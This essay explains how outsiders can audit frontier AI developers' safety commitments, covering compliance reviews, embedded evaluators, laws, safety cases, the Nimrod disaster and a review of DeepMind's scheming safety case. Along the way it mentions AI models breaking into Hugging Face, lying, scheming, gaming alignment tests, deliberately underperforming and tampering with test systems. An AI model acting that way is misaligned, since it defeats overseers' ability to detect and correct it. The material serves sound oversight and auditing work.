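Internal auditors can see the most. They know which engineer to ask, and they can read last year's release logs without negotiating a contract. But they report to managers who may not want to hear what they find, and outsiders rarely see their reports. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats internal reviews as a complement to outside ones. A company can use its own auditors to fix the easy problems first, which shortens the outside review. Many developers may not have even an internal audit, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of their twelve companies a score of zero for it.

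Employees often learn of a problem before any auditor does. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. California law protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally, and tell them each month what the company is doing about the report. Staff reports can't replace an audit, because they depend on somebody noticing the fault and being willing to risk their career to report it.

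### Third-party compliance reviews

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a developer is following its own framework. Homewood and colleagues break the design of such a review into six questions and suggest three levels of ambition for each.

| Question | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
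| What do they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar records | Those, plus process documents and staff interviews | Those, plus daily operations, system logs and the models |
| How do they judge? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
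| What has to wait after a failure? | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until it complies in a broader set of areas |
| When? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accounting firms are included at every level because they have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but they know little about advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR understand advanced AI but have less of that experience, and as of 2025 none had carried out a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm, including law firms and security auditors, on five criteria, and none rated highly on all five.

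The choice of records probably matters most. Under the invented commitment, the company holds back any model over the biological-weapons threshold until a review board confirms its safeguards. In a minimal review, the accountants read the board's minutes, find an approval for each of the ten models discussed there, and report that the company complied. If engineers released an eleventh model without telling the board, the minutes wouldn't mention it. Staff interviews might reveal it if the reviewers happened to ask the right engineer. The release system's logs would show it, but only the comprehensive option includes them. Companies can mix the options, and a list of release dates reveals no trade secrets, so even a minimal review should include one.

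A control is a specific process or measure that a reviewer can test. Homewood and colleagues give five sample controls, each marked yes or no, for the objective that a safety case should remain accurate after a model's release. One is that the company has designated two people to monitor the safety case, and another is that it reviews its threats every quarter. These controls are easier to check than the objective, but the first would still be marked yes if the two monitors did nothing all year. A reviewer could test the objective more directly by picking three changes the company made to the model and looking for a matching change in the safety case.

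The reviewer cannot stop anything, even in the comprehensive option. The company decides in advance which actions would wait for the review, and it could choose which of the reviewer's findings to accept. Staff who know when an annual review is coming can also behave well just for that period. Homewood and colleagues point out that this effect would be useful if the review came before each major release, since people would be most careful when the risk is highest. Companies are likely to resist such reviews because they can delay a launch.

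All three levels test adherence only. Homewood and colleagues deliberately leave adequacy to a separate kind of review. A comprehensive review checks adherence more reliably than a minimal one, but under the condition that xAI once set itself, it would still pass a model that lied in 45% of test cases. Reviewers may still come across evidence about adequacy, especially if they see test results. They may also find commitments so vague that almost any conduct would satisfy them, and Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list these.

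### Assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose broader audits, in which auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use, because a sound test of one model can miss a danger that comes from how the company uses it.

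Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level, or AAL, which describes how much confidence a reader can have in the result:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all advanced AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and takes in risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
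- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** take progressively less on trust, until at AAL-4 the auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

A high assurance level doesn't mean that the safeguards work. An AAL-2 audit could establish very reliably that a company had followed a poor framework. Auditors judge adequacy by comparison with best practice, which is a weak standard when the whole industry is at an early stage. Even a framework combining the best practices of twelve developers would have scored only about half marks in Stelling and colleagues' assessment. An auditor who wants to test adequacy still has to name a harm and ask whether the safeguards would stop it.

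*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirmation from robustness. In confirmation, an outsider checks how the developer did its own assessment. Robustness involves testing the same claim by different methods. Confirmation would catch a developer that had miscounted successful attacks on its filters. If the developer had tried only weak attacks, the outsider would be more likely to find out by attacking the filters independently.

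Audit results can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true. For example, a finding that a model's filters are strong enough would expire if the developer gave the model new tools. This is a good idea, and hired auditors could adopt it now. Many of the paper's signatories work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work but also stand to benefit from demand for audits.

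### METR's staff at Anthropic

An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the developer's monitors cover all internal use, or what staff do when a model misbehaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, where the problem arose much earlier in development than these tests are run. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It was preparing to offer evaluations of this kind itself.

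Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its main procedures. The review was not meant to cover the results of those procedures. In September 2026 Amodei made a broader commitment. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, verify that it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

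Six METR employees now have equipment, desks and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

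METR's reports show the change in terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers would never have heard of a vetoed review, so the lack of redactions is weaker evidence of openness than it seems.

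METR had more access, and on 5 November it published two reports about AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The second finding is the most useful so far from an embedded evaluator, because it concerns whether a commitment's trigger has been met, and the rest of the commitment depends on that.

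The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on the missing evidence, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have disagreed.

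Earlier reviews involved less access but fewer gaps. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that, for its review of Anthropic's February report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that were left out of the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In a separate pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* records that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access may also learn more that they can't disclose.

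### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
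| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

The agreements limit what each organisation can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account. The nonprofit's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to work with a handful of models. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from past training and testing, and safety-case documents. OpenAI decides whether they can see anything more. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment, but Transluce takes no fee.

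Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation. However, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report. The committee is the only body at OpenAI with the power to halt a release, and it otherwise depends on the company's leadership for its briefings, so even an assessment that the public can't read may help it.

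Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo has agreed not to publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a model skipped the review board. If OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't get the release logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

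Evaluators on short visits also miss a lot. Suppose two releases in a year bypass the board, each equally likely to happen at any time. Evaluators who stay for six weeks and see only current work have a 22% chance of being there for at least one. If they stay for four months, the chance is about 55%. Permission to read the past year's logs would be more useful than a visit of either length.

Transluce says its access under OpenAI's safety programme is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments to the White House but not Altman's pledge. He praises the choice of partners, though he is less sure about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work. OpenAI presents the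 agreements as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

The four assessments are mostly about adequacy. Apollo, for instance, directly tests a safeguard by asking whether anybody would detect a model that was working against OpenAI. None of the announced plans covers adherence to the Preparedness Framework, such as whether the Safety Advisory Group sees every result it should. OpenAI could end up with good evidence about its monitors but no outside evidence on whether its staff follow its release procedures.

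### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with the American government on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. Amazon and Microsoft, which also have frameworks, did not sign it.

The agreement had no dates at first. The companies accepted some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX.

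| Deadline | What each company will do | How it could comply without making anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Give an existing team a new name |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Sign a contract for work that starts much later |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Publish a timeline with distant dates |
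| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Write standards that it already meets |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, who would check compliance | Try to hold the meeting and fail |

Anyone can check whether each of these elements is in place. They are a reasonable start, because a company can't get audit findings before it has an auditor. But the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish, and the deadlines don't specify how much an auditor must see, what the public will learn or what happens if a company fails. An outsider who wants to judge the accord in February should ask for the auditor's contract, or at least its scope. The clause on access to past releases would be the most informative.

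### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has applied to developers that have very large models and annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, their danger thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI is based on these duties.

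SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't set a standard for adequacy, require the safeguards to work, or require an outside audit. A developer that finds its framework inconvenient can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because a court can enforce the duty to comply, the framework has more force than an ordinary promise on a website, but this also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to promise less.

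New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now similar to California's law. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have tested whether a developer's framework was adequate, because a developer could have followed its framework and still broken the law. Amendments removed the ban. The remaining differences between the two states are mostly in enforcement. For example, New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, and New York's penalties for repeat violations are up to $3 million.

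The European Union goes further. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they are doing so. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must carry out a framework assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think that its framework is failing. The assessment has two parts:

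- **Adequacy:** whether the framework's processes and measures are appropriate for the risks from the developer's models, as people use them now and are likely to use them over the next year.
- **Adherence:** when and why the developer failed to follow the framework, and what it must do to follow it in future.

The developer carries out this assessment itself and sends it to the EU's AI Office. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. The code therefore addresses the right question, but the developer answers it first. Outside evaluators test models in many cases, but they don't check whether the company follows its framework. The European Commission, as regulator, can challenge the developer's answer. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, call on a developer to restrict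 or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

| | Must the developer follow its framework? | Must the safeguards be adequate? | Can an official stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| EU, AI Act and code | Yes, if it has signed the code | Yes, by its own assessment, which the regulator can challenge | Yes |

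A bill in the US House, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers embed outside evaluators. OpenAI supports it, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour on their own, and that companies must also be required to fix what the testers find. The vulnerabilities that TSA left unresolved support her point.

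### Security, cost and independence

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. In one example they give, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a fault during a compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's data. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. METR believes that they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

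Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers read documents in a supervised room, recording which files they open, and giving each reviewer only what they need. The risk is also much greater for some checks than for others. Copying a model's weights would be a disaster, but a reviewer doesn't need the weights to find out whether a board met before a release. Most tests of adherence need dates, minutes and logs. Tests of adequacy need more dangerous material, such as working attacks on a filter, so it makes sense to reserve the strictest precautions for them.

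The expense is harder to judge because nobody has published the price of a full review. Besides the fees, a review takes up managers' and lawyers' time, and some of that work is the same however small the company is. This could be a serious burden for a small developer, but it is a weak excuse for the largest ones, given that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

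The source of an auditor's funding matters more than the amount, because an auditor that depends on a large client has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors, but none exists for AI.

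Unpaid evaluators can be too close to a developer as well. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR is too small, isn't independent and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

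METR's November review is some evidence against the charge of capture, because a captured evaluator would have been less likely to publish its doubts about Anthropic's threshold. But Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, yet Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. Anthropic could strengthen the arrangement by promising several months' public notice before ending it and letting METR publish a final report.

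There are also very few people qualified to do this checking. METR is assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo and Transluce are small organisations. If METR has a blind spot, outside checks on several developers will miss the same problems. Homewood and colleagues propose combining firms, so that accountants check the records while AI specialists test the models. This would quickly help with checking whether developers keep their commitments, since there are plenty of accountants, but it will take longer to train people who can judge whether a safeguard would stop a capable model.

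Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Developers rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test because it learned in training to game the test. Cotra worries that standards will never develop if everyone must rely on the private judgement of a few evaluators. This is a good reason to object to redactions like those in METR's November report.

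Cotra's objection is strong against certifying that a model is safe, but much weaker against reviewing whether the board saw the test results before the release, which an ordinary auditor could do this month. Developers could answer part of the objection by writing commitments with a number, a date and a named owner, so that the auditors they hire by 31 December have something definite to check.

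## How to reach a verdict from the evidence

A checker who has read a commitment, gone through the developer's records and tested its safeguards will often have conflicting findings. The wording may be strict while the release logs show that engineers ignored it, or a board may only have the power to advise while executives have followed its every recommendation.

When a commitment's wording and the developer's conduct suggest different verdicts, conduct should usually count for more. If engineers released a model in breach of a strict rule, the safeguard failed. If executives have always accepted advice they are free to ignore, the safeguard has worked so far, but only because of those executives, and the verdict should include that.

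The verdict should reflect how the steps in a commitment depend on each other, because averaging the findings can hide a critical failure. Suppose a commitment needs five steps, and four are excellent but the lock on the release system doesn't work. The average would be about 80%, yet a dangerous model could still get out. When every step has to work, the verdict should match the finding for the weakest step. If either of two safeguards could stop the harm alone, the verdict can be based on the stronger one, as long as no single fault can disable both.

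### A ladder of evidence

It helps to grade the evidence for each step separately.

| Rung | What the checker has seen | Example for a review board |
|---|---|---|
| Named in a document | A title or a clause | The framework mentions a board |
| Specified and resourced | Written powers, a standard, and people with time to do the work | The board has a charter and receives full test reports |
| Passed a test | The right response to a planted case or a drill | The board refused a fictional model with weak filters |
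| Worked in a real case under pressure | The right response when somebody powerful wanted a different one | The board held back a launch that the chief executive had announced |

For an outsider, Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function" is at the lowest level. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee ranks higher because of the delays Zico Kolter described in court, but since nobody opposed them, they aren't much evidence of how the committee works under pressure.

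*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) draws a similar distinction when scoring the institutions around OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. It separates mechanisms that are "designed and specified" from those with a "documented invocation", meaning that a real event has triggered them. MoltDAO, a system in which people and AI agents can vote on proposals, had published infrastructure but no record of sustained use, so it would reach only the lower tier.

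Ruan counts only the higher tier in the scores, reasoning that a mechanism nobody has triggered provides no evidence that it works. Ruan admits that this penalises people who build safeguards before they need them, and recommends that future studies report both tiers. The problem is worse for AI developers' frameworks, because a developer hopes never to need a pause clause for catastrophic risks. Ruan's scheme has no tier for tests such as planted cases, and adding one would solve much of the problem.

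Two raters using Ruan's criteria mostly agreed, but they disagreed most about governing bodies that were only partly in place. One counted a foundation that OpenClaw had announced, while the other wanted to see it operating. They decided that an announcement wasn't enough, and the same rule is sensible for a developer's new review board.

The ladder is only a rough guide. A difficult planted case can be better evidence than an easy real one, and a board's refusal three years ago is weak evidence about the current board if all its members have changed. A real success may also have been luck. A checker should therefore look for evidence on the lower rungs even when a safeguard has reached the top one.

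An absence of harm isn't on the ladder. The safeguard may have worked, or perhaps no model was dangerous enough to test it, nobody tried to misuse one, something else prevented the harm, or the harm hasn't come to light. When disasters are rare, years without one are likely whether or not the safeguard works. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%, five years without one are 99.5% likely with the safeguard and 95% likely without it, so those five years are very weak evidence that it works.

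Clean test results have a similar weakness. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that safety cases for AI tend to treat a model as safe to release because its developer found nothing wrong at the end of development. Aircraft engineers test their engines, but their confidence also comes from the decisions they made throughout the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone can't show that a critical system meets the very low failure rate it needs. People also have to understand how the system works, which they consider infeasible for today's AI. They recommend surrounding AI with simpler safeguards that engineers do understand. A lock on a release system is one such safeguard, so a checker can reasonably trust it more than the model's own refusals.

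### How to build a safety case

A safety case sets out the evidence in a form that makes gaps easier to find. It has four parts:

- **Claim:** what is supposed to be true, of which system, in what circumstances and until when.
- **Argument:** why the evidence supports the claim.
- **Evidence:** test results, logs, records of decisions and so on.
- **Defeaters:** reasons the argument could fail. Some would show that the claim is false, such as a release that skipped the board. Others would only weaken the evidence, such as board members having recognised the planted cases.

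The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues found a published example that gave evidence for the claim that an AI system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. A developer would make the same mistake if it offered the minutes of twelve meetings as proof that its board blocks dangerous releases. The minutes show that the board met, but someone still has to explain why it would refuse to approve a dangerous release.

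Here is a short safety case for the invented commitment about biological weapons.

**Claim.** Until 30 June 2027, the company will not publicly release a model over the threshold if a novice could get past its safeguards.

The release system won't release a model without the board's approval, and the board approves a model only if its safeguards meet a written standard. A dangerous model can therefore be released only if the testers miss the danger, the board misjudges the model, or someone bypasses the approval requirement. The evidence indicates that each of these is unlikely.

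| Part of the argument | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find every model over the threshold | Test reports for each release, some of which an outside team has repeated | A model might do badly on purpose |
| The board judges the safeguards correctly | Its decisions on planted reports | The team that wants the launch could leave a bad result out of a real report |
| Nobody can release a model without the board | An inspector's failed attempt to do so | An administrator could switch off the lock |

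The company can deal with a defeater by finding evidence that rules the problem out, changing the safeguard, or narrowing the claim. For example, it could require a second person to agree before anyone switches off the lock, and alert the board automatically. If some doubt remains, a named person should estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. He is partly right, because people who set out to argue that their system is safe tend to conclude that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development. Either description can be accurate, depending on who writes the safety case and whether anyone tries to prove it wrong.

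### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during mid-air refuelling. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have prevented the loss.

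The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of the errors.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
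| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected much of this. But none of them had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

According to the review's executive summary, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open", including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The ministry's team later rated that hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. A checker with a list would have found a safety case, a record of hazards and an independent adviser's approval. The work was also well resourced, taking four years and several hundred thousand pounds. But apparently nobody had tested the safety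 case's claims, even by looking in the compartment for the fire suppression system.

The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became what Haddon-Cave called a paperwork exercise. But the aircraft had changed during those years. BAE's predecessor fitted the permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, and the air force began using the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it gave a model new tools and still relied on the model's harmless first year as evidence that it was safe.

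Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also wanted the ministry's own staff to write them, with help from crews and mechanics. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Defence Equipment and Support notes that the government did create an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

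Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house makes sense for AI developers too, since their staff know the most about their models. But those staff also have a stake in the conclusion, so outsiders need to challenge what they write. He complained that audits of safety cases looked at the process and not the substance. An outside review of one of Google DeepMind's safety cases shows what checking the substance involves.

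### The review of DeepMind's scheming safety case

A model is scheming if it secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way. The argument had two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to have a basic awareness of its own situation.
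2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about one day a week for three months looking for ways the conclusion might not follow. Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group wouldn't settle on one view too early. They then checked the logic and the evidence, worked out for themselves how a model could cause harm inside the company, and wrote three counter-cases (structured arguments that the conclusion is not justified). DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

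They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 as evidence against the first premise. A faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth, because ordinary controls let it through. DeepMind could answer this by limiting its claim to deliberate, hidden sabotage, but it would then need a separate argument about accidents. Their evidence against the second premise is that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing, which was whether the model would notice that it had to edit a configuration file. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

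One counter-case is about the organisation. Barrett and colleagues argue that test results can't justify releasing a potentially very dangerous system unless the developer also shows that it has four kinds of organisational safeguard:

- **Control over changes.** Results for one version of a model may not apply after an update.
- **Trustworthy tests.** Somebody independent has to check the test system, which a model used inside the company might be able to tamper with.
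- **Authority to stop.** Staff need a defined way to escalate a concern, and somebody needs a veto that commercial pressure can't override. DeepMind's own safety case listed economic pressure to reduce oversight as a defeater, but offered no organisational commitment in response.
- **Competence and culture.** The people doing the tests have to be qualified, learn from incidents and be able to report problems without blame.

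The reviewers say that any one of these gaps is enough to undermine the safety case. If a model can't cause severe harm and never changes, a defender of DeepMind could fairly reply that the company's culture hardly matters. But developers keep updating their models and trying to make them more capable. Feakins and colleagues also think that organisational evidence becomes more important as models improve.

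However, the counter-case shows only that the published argument omits these safeguards. DeepMind may have them, and its framework does require a governance body to approve safety cases. On this evidence, the right verdict on its organisational safeguards is "untested" rather than "fails".

The reviewers couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They judged it by the stricter standard for a release decision, which may be unfair. They also say its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the method they used, so their conclusion that the method worked well needs support from other teams.

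Their recommendations are useful in any case. A developer should:

- state which decision the safety case supports;
- describe the whole system, including the model's tools and the people who oversee it;
- say what evidence would overturn the conclusion, and which changes would make it invalid;
- give trusted reviewers controlled access to confidential evidence.

Reviewers should analyze the dangers themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and try to refute the developer's argument. This needn't always take four person-months, because the team had noticed many of the main problems on its first reading and got little it could use directly from a formal exercise in weighing the evidence.

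Barrett and colleagues also want every safety case to limit how long it remains valid. DeepMind's was meant to cover "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but the reviewers point out that no measurable condition would end it sooner. A verdict on a commitment needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it early.

### A verdict on the invented commitment

A checker can use four verdicts, each of which applies to one stated harm:

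- **Fails:** a necessary step broke down in a test or a real case, or the design could not stop the harm even if everyone followed it.
- **Untested:** no necessary step is known to fail, but at least one has nothing behind it except documents and resources.
- **Works only while conditions hold:** every necessary step has passed a test or worked in a real case, but the result depends on something that could easily change.
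- **Works:** the same, without such a condition.

Suppose a checker finishes examining the invented commitment on 1 January 2027. The harm is still a novice making a known pathogen with a released model's help. All the findings are made up.

| Step | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find models over the threshold | They tested all nine models released last year, and two were over it. An outside team repeated four of the tests and agreed. Nobody retests a model that gets new tools. | Passed a test |
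| The board receives the results in time | Both full reports arrived ten days before the meeting | Worked in real cases, without pressure |
| The board refuses weak safeguards | It refused all ten planted reports with weak filters and approved nine of ten sound ones. In May it delayed an announced launch for three weeks until engineers had fixed the filters. | Worked under pressure |
| The release system enforces a refusal | An inspector couldn't release a dummy model without approval. A partner's platform has no lock, but has never offered a model over the threshold. | Passed a test, on the company's own platform |
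| Someone withdraws a model if its filters stop working | The framework names an officer, but there is no procedure and nobody has held a drill | Named in a document |

The verdict is **works only while conditions hold**. The first four steps are enough to stop the harm as long as:

- the company offers models over the threshold only on its own platform;
- nobody gives an approved model new tools without testing it again;
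- nobody finds a practical way past the filters.

The fifth step is necessary only if the last condition fails. If somebody publishes a jailbreak that a novice could copy, the company will be relying on a procedure nobody has tried, and the verdict will no longer apply.

The checker should publish the uncertainty along with the verdict. Even if the board correctly refused in all ten cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26%. Someone who needs to know that the rate is below 5% should treat the commitment as untested by that standard.

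If the inspector had managed to release the dummy model, the commitment would fail, however good the board's decisions were. Without the planted reports and the delayed launch, it would be untested, because nobody would know whether the board could refuse. For a verdict of "works", the company would have to put the lock on its partner's platform, require new tests whenever a model gets new tools, and show in an unannounced drill that it can withdraw a model quickly.

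The verdict expires on 30 June 2027. It expires sooner if one of the conditions is no longer met, if most of the board's members leave, or if the company trains a model much more capable than those it has tested. Once the verdict expires, the commitment counts as untested until somebody checks it again, even if nothing has gone wrong.
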